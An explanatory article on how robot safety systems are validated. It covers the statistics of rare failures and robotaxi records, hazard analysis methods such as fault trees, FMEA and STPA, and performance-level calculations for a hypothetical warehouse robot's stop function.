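# Validating robot safety systems when catastrophic failures are too rare to measure

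## What does a robot's safety system do, and what would it mean to validate it?

A robot's safety system is the set of sensors, controllers and stopping devices that keeps the robot from injuring people when something else goes wrong. For a factory arm, it may be little more than a fence with a switch that cuts the power when somebody opens the gate. Mobile robots and humanoids have to carry their protection with them, and a surgical robot has to protect a patient who cannot move out of the way. Engineers call this field functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard on it, IEC 61508. A guide to that standard (IEC 2004) describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. One example is a sensor that switches off a motor before the windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation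 on the same windings may protect people just as well, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

Validating a safety system means showing that it will prevent the injuries it is meant to prevent. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), adapting an international guide, defines harm as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. IEC's vocabulary defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a heavy moving arm is a crushing hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary.

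Some engineers use "hazard" more narrowly, to mean a condition of the whole system in which an accident can happen. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The hazard is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the robot will hurt nobody if the pavement is empty. Safety engineers mostly try to keep the machine out of the hazardous condition.

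No machine has zero risk. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. For example, the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military service. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle on the level through debate.

### A warehouse robot and its safety functions

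A warehouse robot that fetches boxes might have a wheeled base with an arm mounted on top. A learned controller, which is a neural network trained on data, steers the wheels and moves the arm. A laser scanner at shin height sweeps a beam horizontally across the area ahead and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. The scanner sends its output to a separate safety controller, a small computer running a fixed program, which can stop the robot regardless of the learned controller's commands.

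Suppose, for illustration, that the company that runs the warehouse sets a target of at most one serious injury per million operating hours. A real target would come from a risk assessment and a decision about how much risk is tolerable.

The designer should try to remove a hazard before adding protection against it. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of the German accident insurers, puts redesign ahead of safeguards and accepts warnings and instructions as a substitute only in exceptional cases. A slower robot with a lighter arm, for example, poses less risk. Safety functions handle most of the risk that remains. A safety function is an action the safety system takes to keep risk acceptable, and the warehouse robot's most important one is to stop when a person comes too close.

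Every safety function has two requirements, which IEC illustrates with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The first is what the function must do. When somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The second is how likely the function must be to work. Engineers call this likelihood safety integrity, and the required level rises with the severity of the possible injury and with how often people lift the cover.

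The stop is meant to bring the robot into a safe state, in which it can no longer cause the harm in question. For the wheels, that means standing still with the drive power off. The arm needs more care because gravity still pulls on it when the motors are off. Hauke and colleagues therefore call for extra measures on vertical axes, such as a mechanical brake. A two-legged robot that loses power may also fall over.

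A guardrail is any component that checks or limits what the main controller does. It may be a simple rule, such as a speed cap, or a learned model. A monitor is a guardrail that is separate from the main controller, watches for danger, and can block an action or trigger a safe state. The warehouse robot's scanner and safety controller together form a monitor.

*Safety* recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do no harm. The chapter uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and more violently. A relief valve keeps the pressure from getting that high, even in a tank with thinner walls. Training the learned controller better is like thickening the walls, and adding the monitor is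 like adding the valve.

### One demand, from start to finish

A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act. In an invented example, the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second, and its safety controller is programmed to stop it whenever the scanner detects anything within 1.3 metres.

A worker steps out of a side aisle 1.3 metres ahead of the robot and freezes. The scanner detects her legs on its next sweep. The safety controller compares the measured distance with its limit and cuts the signal that keeps the drives powered. Detection and decision together take 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.3 metres. The brakes then slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second, so it needs another 0.75 metres to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration). It stops 0.25 metres from her.

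Hauke and colleagues draw every safety function as a chain of this kind, from sensor through logic to actuator. They recommend tracing the chain backwards from the dangerous movement, asking what drives that movement and what prevents it. The whole chain has to work, and a certificate for the scanner alone doesn't cover the brakes.

Failures along the chain are either random or systematic. Random hardware failures come from wear or physical breakdown, and engineers can estimate their rate from component data. Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design or software, and they recur whenever the triggering conditions do. Software bugs are the clearest example. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces notes from an ISO report that describe a bug as a fault that is already present and causes a failure when input data activate it.

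| Step | Random hardware failure | Systematic failure |
|---|---|---|
| The person steps out | None; no equipment has acted yet | The designer assumed people would appear farther away, or that nobody would lean out above the beam |
| The scanner detects her | The laser or its receiver dies | A bracket blocks part of the scanner's view |
| The safety controller decides | A chip or an output relay fails | The program has a bug, or a mode meant for loading leaves the function switched off |
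| The brakes act | A relay contact welds shut, or a brake spring breaks | The designer sized the brakes for a lighter load |
| The robot stops and stays stopped | The arm's holding brake wears out and slips | The floor is slicker than the designer assumed, or the robot restarts while she is still there |

The slick floor shows the difference between the two kinds of failure. Suppose dust halves the robot's braking. After rolling 0.3 metres, the robot now needs another 1.5 metres to stop, and it reaches the worker at almost 0.9 metres per second even though every component is working properly. New brakes of the same design would not help. Hauke and colleagues write that only modifying the design, the manufacturing process, the operating methods or the documentation can eliminate the cause of a systematic failure.

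Duplicating equipment helps against random failures but much less against systematic ones. Hauke and colleagues describe two standard industrial controllers working side by side, so that either can stop the machine if the other breaks. A surge in their shared power supply can still disable both. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections.

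A protective system can thus fail when somebody needs it, so the ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, assigns even a self-checking design some probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that a safety function fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. The injury target limits how high this probability can be for the robot's stop. Suppose people step into the robot's path once every ten operating hours, one failed stop in ten causes a serious injury, and the robot cannot hurt anyone in any other way. To meet the target, the stop may then fail on at most one demand in 10,000.

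That allowance has to cover both kinds of failure, but good numbers exist for only one of them. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states in its introduction that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. IEC still lets manufacturers claim the target figure for a safety function once they have met all the standard's requirements. The claimed figure therefore rests partly on component data and partly on a judgement, drawn from industrial experience, that a disciplined process keeps design errors rare enough.

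### Verification and validation

Verification asks whether a system meets its specification. Validation asks whether the specification, once met, prevents the harm.

Suppose the warehouse robot's specification requires it to halt within 1.05 metres of travel after anything comes within 1.3 metres. Testers can put a dummy leg in its path a thousand times and measure every stop. If the robot passes every time, that is good verification. But suppose a worker steps out from between two racks only 0.8 metres ahead, and the robot hits him while still meeting the specification. More tests with the dummy at 1.3 metres would never reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the specification. To find it, testers need to know how close the racks stand to the robot's lane and how people step out from between them. These facts are part of the operating conditions, which are the places, tasks, people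 and environments for which the manufacturer claims the robot is safe.

Practitioners do not always use the words this way. Hauke and colleagues use "validation" to mean examining whether the safety-related parts meet the specified requirements. They leave much of the question of whether the specification is right to earlier steps, where they want somebody from outside the project to check it for completeness and contradictions. They also warn that a control system reduces risk only if the designer defined the safety function correctly from the start. A certificate of validation in this sense is therefore not by itself evidence that the requirements were right.

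Early robot accidents show that a safety specification can miss some of the ways people reach a robot. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but he hopped over the fence and the arm crushed him. In 1984 an American die-casting operator who wanted to clean up scrap metal crossed a safety rail instead of using its interlocked entrance, and the back end of the robot crushed him. Posch reports no fault in either interlock. Both protected the entrance that the designers expected people to use. Designers now have to consider other ways in too. Hauke and colleagues include reasonably foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment, including the defeat of safeguards.

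A death at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979 comes closer to the warehouse robot. The automated inventory system was giving trouble, so Robert Williams went to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, still active, crushed him in the storage rack. IEC's list of causes of dangerous failure includes specifications that omit safety functions for some modes of operation, so someone has to anticipate modes such as a person retrieving parts while the machines around him keep running.

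Robots that perceive and decide for themselves add many more such situations. The National Academies point to ISO 21448, a separate standard for road vehicles, which covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities.

It is doubtful whether the learned controller can even be verified. Learned models have no meaningful functional specification, according to *Safety*, and their developers may be unable to say what correct behaviour would be. An instruction like "Fetch the box without hurting anyone" gives a tester little to measure. The safety controller's task can be specified in one sentence using two distances, which is a strong reason to base the safety claim on the monitor and rely less on the network that drives the robot.

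### What the claim can rest on

A single robot would have to run day and night for about 114 years to complete a million hours, so the company cannot check its target by putting the robot to work and waiting for injuries. Because injuries are rare, a short trial without any is weak evidence that the robot meets the target. The company also cannot test every situation beforehand. According to the IEC, safety systems built from programmable electronics are usually so complex that nobody can in practice determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour, although testing remains essential. The company therefore needs evidence other than a count of injuries to show that the robot meets its target.

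Engineers have several kinds of evidence to draw on:

- Design analysis works through how each part of the safety architecture (the arrangement of sensors, controllers, monitors and stopping devices) can fail, and what the other parts do about it.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows.
- Simulation puts a virtual robot through dangerous situations that nobody would stage with a real person.
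- Physical tests and operating hours show how the actual machine behaves in the situations it has met.
- Reports of incidents and near misses, events that came close to causing harm and did not, can bring up causes that the designers overlooked.

The developer then assembles the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use.

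## Why do the worst failures not show up in operating data?

If a robot has no serious injuries on record, either its safety system works or the robot hasn't run long enough to encounter the conditions that make the system fail. Statisticians can calculate how long a clean record must be before luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

### How long a clean record has to be

If serious injuries occur independently at a constant average rate of r per operating hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most r, a tester needs a T long enough that a robot with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a serious injury. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/r. The same rule works for miles or demands. Engineers call all of these exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred.

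The warehouse company's target is one serious injury per million hours. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, it needs 3 million hours without a serious injury. A hundred robots working 4,000 hours a year each would take 7.5 years to reach that total. After one year without a serious injury, the company could claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below 7.5 per million hours.

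The 95% means that a robot at the limit would fail the test 19 times out of 20. The probability that this particular robot is safe also depends on what the assessor already had reason to believe about the design.

Robots that are safer than the target often fail such a test too. One that is twice as safe has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million hours without an injury, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

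If one injury occurs during the test, the test has to run longer, because the tester must now show that robots with an injury rate at the limit would have only a 5% chance of causing one injury or none. The equation becomes e^(−rT)(1 + rT) = 0.05, and the required time is 4.74 million hours, or almost 12 years for the hundred robots. Two injuries raise it to 6.3 million hours.

The company also has to decide in advance how many injuries the test allows. Suppose it plans to stop at 3 million hours if there have been no injuries, and to continue to 4.74 million if there has been one. A robot whose injury rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

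### Why debugging does not rescue the estimate

Aircraft control software has to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took as their example a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The two NASA researchers calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure:

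| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that such systems are usually too expensive to build more than ten copies, and that a single failure is too few for a good estimate anyway.

The warehouse target is 10,000 times looser than this. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below one per 10 million hours, so the warehouse target falls in their moderate range. Testing against it would take a very long time, but a patient company could finish. A separate, stricter target for deaths, or for accidents that injure several people at once, would be closer to the aircraft figures.

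When a program fails, testers normally fix the bug and continue, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it to predict how reliable the latest version is. If the method worked at very low failure rates, nobody would have to test the final version for thousands of years.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the data of an earlier experiment with six programs. One program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 at the first stage of debugging to 0.00077 by the sixth. The fitted line implied that each further fix would cut the failure probability to about a quarter. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the aircraft target is about three failures per million billion inputs. According to the line, the program would reach that target after 23 fixes.

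Testers have to find each bug before they can fix it. By the same trend line, the 23rd bug causes a failure about once in 100 trillion inputs, so testers would need to run about that many to find it. At ten inputs a second, that would take 340,000 years. The figures for the six programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues unchanged. For the program with 23 fixes, it would have to hold until failures were more than 100 billion times rarer than at the last measurement, and the experiment provides no evidence that it does.

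Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a failure-free record implies about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half.

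On that reasoning, 3 million hours without a serious injury give the warehouse company an even chance of another 3 million. To be 99% sure that the next million hours will be free of serious injuries, it would need to have already completed 99 million such hours. An assessor with good reasons to trust the design can start with more confidence, but those reasons have to come from something other than the test.

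### Safety functions that act rarely

Some systems can be tested enough to verify a very low failure rate, because they act rarely and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that receives one input a day, where each test takes a tenth of a second. Testers could check the one-in-a-billion target in 1.32 years, compared with more than a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli warn against expecting this often. Slow systems usually do more work per input, so each test takes longer, and somebody has to check whether every answer was right.

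The warehouse robot's stop fits the exception fairly well. People step into the robot's path about once every ten hours, and the stop is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. By the 3/r rule, the company needs 30,000 demands without a failure, which would take 300,000 hours of ordinary operation. A test rig that puts a dummy leg in front of the robot every two minutes would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks running day and night. The company could also easily see whether the robot stopped in time.

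The result applies only to demands like those tested on the rig. Even 30,000 successes at 1.3 metres on a clean floor are no evidence about a worker who steps out at 0.8 metres or about a dusty floor, so the variety of conditions matters more than the number of repetitions. The rig also fits many demands into 1,000 hours. A relay may wear with each operation, but a laser that ages by the hour ages only 1,000 hours in the test, so the company still needs component data for failures caused by ageing over time.

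### Self-driving cars and the fatality rate

Robot makers cannot use dummies to recreate every situation that kills people on the road, so developers of self-driving cars have relied heavily on driving in real traffic. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving they would need, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark.

The 3/r rule gives 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that a car is no worse than that. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. More ambitious questions need far more driving:

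| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes so long because it requires observing about 96 deaths. The relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths, so halving it takes four times as many. The mileage in the last row gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. Detecting a 5% improvement instead would take 215 billion miles.

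As a fleet gets safer, there are fewer deaths from which to estimate its fatality rate, so measuring that rate to a given precision takes more miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the human benchmark also fell, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. However, a large fleet has since driven well over the mileage they said was needed to measure rates of injuries and ordinary crashes.

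Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is just short of the smallest mileage Kalra and Paddock give for deaths. Their figure applies only if nobody has died in a crash involving the cars, so Waymo's mileage alone does not settle the fatality question.

At least two of Waymo's crashes in that period were fatal. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. It was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat, according to NBC's Shaban. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it pulled into a parking lot, landed in front of another car and later died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing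 into Waymos* (2026). A third person died in a crash in Dallas in August, after the June cut-off, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). By the end of that month Waymo had been involved in three fatal collisions and was not considered at fault in any of them, according to Metzger's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026).

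Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 275 million miles with no fatal events and about 578 million with two. Leaving out both crashes because neither appears to have been Waymo's fault would make the comparison uneven, since the American death rate includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong. Excluding blameless drivers from both sides would lower the human benchmark and so increase the miles required.

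Even the 578 million is only a rough guide, because the benchmark counts deaths and the Waymo cases are crashes. In an example from Waymo's safety page, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A careful comparison would count vehicles in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes between its cars and human drivers, so it gives no separate figure for them. It counts deaths in a category called "serious injury or worse", in which it reports far fewer crashes than human drivers have. Including deaths there makes sense because a car that rarely injured people but often killed them would look safe in a count of injuries alone.

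The roads differ too. The American death rate covers every kind of road in all weather, while Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five metropolitan areas with little snow. Because Waymo has few freeway miles, it compares itself with human drivers only on surface streets. That is a sensible way to compare like with like, but the record still includes little driving on freeways or in winter weather.

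A car can leave the conditions its safety record covers. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. The crash would not count in Waymo's comparison with human drivers because neither vehicle touched the Waymo. The comparison includes only crashes in which the Waymo hits something or something hits it, because police data on human drivers work the same way.

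### Changed robots, small fleets and learning from rare events

The 3/r rule also assumes that the robot stays the same. Suppose the warehouse company updates its software every three months. Its hundred robots collect 100,000 hours on each version, so a quarter without a serious injury supports only a claim of fewer than 30 serious injuries per million hours. Combining data from several quarters supports a stronger claim, but only if no update has made the robot more dangerous. The company has to argue that this is true based on what each update changed.

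Waymo faces the same choice and mostly pools its miles across software releases. It explains that splitting them by release would leave too little data for each one, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has performed overall, but it provides weaker evidence about newly released software. Waymo relies on a separate approval process for each release.

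A fix for a known failure may not work. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software fix across its fleet because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. The American road-safety regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). A developer who deletes a failure from the record once engineers have fixed its cause would be relying on a fix that does not yet have its own operating record.

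Changes to the site matter just as much. If the warehouse manager moves the racks closer to the robot's lane, people who used to appear 2 metres from the robot now appear at 0.8 metres. The robot and its software are the same, but the earlier operating hours were recorded when the dangerous situation hardly ever arose.

Humanoids have a more basic problem, because most makers have few of them working regularly among people. Fifty humanoids working 2,000 hours a year would need 30 years to reach 3 million hours. Their maker could combine hours from different jobs, but hours spent moving empty bins behind a barrier are little evidence of how safely a humanoid carries boxes past people on a staircase. Hours from earlier models are also weak evidence if the new model is heavier or balances differently.

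Rare events also make it hard for a learned controller to improve. *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, 2024) named this problem and describes safety-critical events as so infrequent that most driving data contain almost no information about them. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on batches of examples. If one recorded episode in a million contains a person stepping out from between racks, a batch of 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of including such an episode. In the other 99% of batches, the network gets no correction for handling that situation badly.

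Scoring the network on the same kind of data would not reveal the weakness, because a network that always hit the person between the racks but handled everything else perfectly would be right in 999,999 episodes out of a million. Ordinary operation supplies very few examples of any danger, and developers can deliberately collect or simulate more only for the dangers they have thought of.

### Would larger fleets solve the problem?

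A company with enough robots can quickly collect the missing hours for moderately rare injuries. Ten thousand warehouse robots would work 40 million hours a year, so they would reach 3 million in about four weeks. If none of them seriously injured anyone in that time, the company would have direct evidence that it meets its target under those conditions.

A company would have to run 10,000 robots among people for four weeks to show that they meet the target rate of serious injuries. If the true rate were ten times the target, about 30 people would be seriously injured in that time. The measurement comes too late to justify the decision to deploy, although the company can limit the harm by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as hours without a serious injury accumulate.

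Robotaxi fleets are on the way to driving enough miles for at least a rough comparison of their death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026, about 51 million of them in the previous three months. If its cars halve the human death rate, Waymo would need 1.1 to 1.8 billion miles in total to show this with the confidence and detection chance that Kalra and Paddock used. The range reflects different ways of treating small counts. At the current pace, reaching that total would take four to eight years, and less if the fleet grows. Showing a 20% improvement, for which Kalra and Paddock calculated 11 billion miles, would take more than half a century at that pace.

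Other companies' fleets add less evidence than their size suggests. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), American robotaxi operators must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Similarly, if a humanoid robot maker published injuries but not working hours, its customers couldn't calculate an injury rate.

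The arithmetic also treats failures as independent, but robots that share software can fail together. A thousand cars on the same network therefore don't provide a thousand independent tests of whether the network will fail. In April 2026, the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan. Cars stopped across the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI.

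A bad software update could cause a failure across a whole fleet, and the relevant exposure for that kind of failure is the number of updates. A company that installs one update a week has 52 trials a year, whether it owns a hundred robots or a million. If it goes a year without a fleet-wide failure, it can conclude from the 3/r rule, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 6% of its updates would cause one.

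## How is a safety system justified by analysing its design?

Engineers have to justify putting a robot among people before it has enough operating hours to show that it is safe, so they argue from its design. They work out how the robot could hurt somebody and how likely its protections are to fail. The National Academies put hazard analysis first, followed by risk assessment, mitigation, written safety requirements and design. Verification and validation come next, and maintenance and monitoring continue for as long as the robot is in use.

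### From a hazard to a required level

The warehouse robot could crush a hand with its arm, drop a box on somebody's foot or run into a worker. Analysts list such hazards before choosing any protection, then judge how severe and how likely each injury would be. Because a collision at 1.5 metres per second could break a worker's leg against a rack, and people step into the robot's path about once every ten hours, the risk of collision must be reduced.

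The designer tries to remove the hazard first. If the gearing limited the robot to 1 metre per second, it would stop within 0.53 metres instead of 1.05. The faster robot would hit a worker who stepped out from between racks 0.8 metres ahead, but the slower one would stop in time. If dust on the floor halved the braking, the slower robot would need 0.87 metres to stop, still well short of the 1.3 metres at which the scanner normally detects people. The lower speed would help even if no designer had thought about dust. But it would also slow every delivery, so the company may keep the higher speed and rely on the scanner to trigger a stop.

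The riskier the hazard, the more reliable the stop has to be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for machine control systems, sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a to e (ISO, 2023). To find the required level, the designer asks whether the injury could be permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could usually get out of the way. For the warehouse robot, the injury could be permanent, exposure is infrequent, and a worker who freezes cannot get away, so its stop must meet level d. If people were in the robot's path all day, the stop would have to meet level e.

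Each level stands for a range of dangerous failure rates, which IDEC, a maker of industrial switches and sensors, lists as follows:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

A dangerous failure prevents the safety function from acting. A relay stuck closed is dangerous because the motors keep their power, while one stuck open only leaves the robot stopped in the aisle.

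IEC's general standard uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. For functions that act often, SIL 2 and SIL 3 cover the same ranges of failure rates as performance levels d and e, respectively. For functions that act less than once a year, the standard instead uses the probability of failure on demand, which for SIL 2 is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The robot's stop acts about every ten hours, so its level refers to failures per hour.

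### Three ways to search for causes

Fault tree analysis starts with the accident and works backwards. The analyst writes "the robot does not stop for a worker 1.3 metres ahead" at the top of the tree, then lists below it the events that could each cause this: the scanner misses the worker, the safety controller gives no stop command, the motors keep their power, or the brakes fail.

Power reaches the motors through two contactors (heavy-duty relays) wired one after the other. The motors keep their power only if both contactors stick, so the analyst joins those two events with an AND gate. If each contactor sticks on one demand in 1,000, both stick on one in a million, provided they fail independently. The analyst therefore adds another branch for anything that could make both stick at once, such as a short circuit that welds their contacts.

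Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the individual parts. For each part, the analyst records how it can fail, what the robot would then do and how the failure would be detected.

| Failure | Effect | How anybody would find out |
|---|---|---|
| One contactor welds shut | None yet, because the other still cuts the power | The safety controller checks both contactors after each stop |
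| A brake spring weakens | The robot takes longer to stop | Only a brake test would show it |
| The scanner's window gets scratched | The robot keeps stopping for nothing | Workers complain, or somebody bypasses the scanner |

The scratched window doesn't appear in the fault tree because it causes unnecessary stops, not a failure to stop for a worker. In an FMEA, the analyst examines every part, so they find the scratched window and can then see that false stops tempt people to bypass the scanner. But the analyst usually considers one failure at a time, so they can easily miss combinations such as the two stuck contactors.

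System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. The analyst diagrams who or what controls the robot, then checks whether it could be dangerous to leave out each command, to give it at all, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.

Suppose the analyst asks whether the restart command could come too early. This could happen if a worker makes the robot stop and then climbs onto the lowest shelf to reach a box. Her legs leave the scanner's beam, the safety controller registers the path as clear, and the robot starts moving while she leans out in front of it. The stop worked and no part failed, so neither the fault tree nor the FMEA table includes this accident.

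*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to a similar machine, a robot that drives at up to 2 metres per second among warehouse workers and uses a neural network to combine its laser and camera data. Negri, who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, presented the analysis at a workshop at MIT. It lists three hazards, nine unsafe control actions and nine selected scenarios that could lead to them.

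In one scenario, a passing robot blocks the laser's view for 67 milliseconds, just as somebody walks into the hidden area. In another, 50 robots share a system designed for 20, and the processing delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, each robot would travel another 0.32 metres before it responded. In a third, a change in the warehouse lighting lowers the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off an alarm.

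Negri argues that fault trees and FMEA assume engineers can list the faults in advance, and that this assumption fails for large fleets of learning-based robots. He lists nine unsafe actions and considers two of them very hard to find with FMEA. In one, the perception software is slow to correct its estimate of the robot's position, and in the other, it misidentifies something unfamiliar with high confidence.

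STPA gives analysts a reason to examine robots that are working as designed, but it still depends on them imagining what could go wrong. For example, in one of Negri's scenarios the network misses people in yellow vests, a possibility someone had to think of. Negri also offers no trial in which separate teams applied the three methods to the same robot, so it remains unclear how much more STPA finds than the other two.

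STPA also does not produce a failure probability, so somebody still has to decide how reliable each protection must be. One of Negri's requirements is that the perception system detect the hazard in at least 98% of 50,000 scenarios, which a robot could meet while missing 1,000. If those scenarios were typical demands, and nothing else stopped the robot, it would fail 200 times as often as the warehouse company can allow. Negri presents the design as work in progress, with a pilot on ten robots still to be scheduled.

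### From component data to a performance level

Once the designer has chosen the parts, somebody has to check that the stop reaches level d. A dangerous failure of the scanner, the safety controller, the contactors or the brakes would disable the stop, so the designer estimates a rate for each and adds them up. According to Pilz, which makes safety equipment, devices that check themselves, such as a safety controller, come with a failure rate from the manufacturer. For parts that wear, such as relays and valves, the manufacturer gives a life in switching cycles, and the designer estimates how often the part will switch.

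The cycle life is called B10D. Lundteigen, in a university chapter on machinery safety, defines B10 as the number of cycles until 10% of the parts have failed, and the D restricts the count to dangerous failures. Suppose the contactor's B10D is 1.3 million cycles. The robot switches off its motors whenever it halts for a person, a cart or a loading job, about 30 times an hour. At 4,000 working hours a year, each contactor switches 120,000 times, so 10% of them will have failed dangerously after 10.8 years. ISO 13849-1 converts this into a mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD):

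MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × cycles per year) = 1,300,000 / (0.1 × 120,000) ≈ 108 years

The factor of 0.1 assumes a constant failure rate, at which about 10% of parts fail within the first tenth of the mean time. A mean time of 108 years means that if 108 contactors are in service, about one a year will fail dangerously. No contactor will last that long, because wear makes failures more frequent later on. Maintenance staff therefore have to replace the contactors after 10.8 years.

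The standard credits a channel of this kind with an average of at most 100 years between dangerous failures, which is 1,140 dangerous failures per billion hours. Level d allows at most 1,000, so a single contactor would not be enough even if every other part never failed. The second contactor puts the arrangement in the standard's category 3, in which no single fault may disable the function.

How much the second contactor helps depends partly on diagnostic coverage, which IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023) defines as the rate of detectable dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. After every stop, the safety controller checks that both contactors have opened, and if one has not, it keeps the robot at a standstill. Suppose this check catches 90% of dangerous failures. The chance that one of the two contactors is already stuck and undetected is then about 2%, averaged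 over the 20-year service life that the standard normally assumes. A failure of the other contactor would disable the stop, and this would happen at a rate of about 23 per billion hours (2% of 1,140).

A common cause could also disable both contactors. Under the standard, the designer scores the precautions against this on a 100-point checklist, and the design needs at least 65 points. In an emergency-stop example from kyawminthu20's *ISO 13849-1:2023*, separate cable routing earns 15 points and using different kinds of input device earns 20. Two identical contactors earn nothing for diversity but can still pass on the remaining 80 points. A design that passes may assume that 2% of dangerous failures affect both channels, which adds another 23 dangerous failures per billion hours. The 2% is a convention, and nobody has measured it on this robot.

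With illustrative figures for the other parts, the whole stop function comes to this:

| Part | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 80 | Manufacturer |
| Safety controller | 10 | Manufacturer |
| Two contactors | 46 | Calculated from their cycle life |
| Two brakes | 60 | Calculated from their cycle life |
| Whole stop function | 196 | Sum |

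The total is about 0.2 per million hours, which is within level d.

### What level d leaves out

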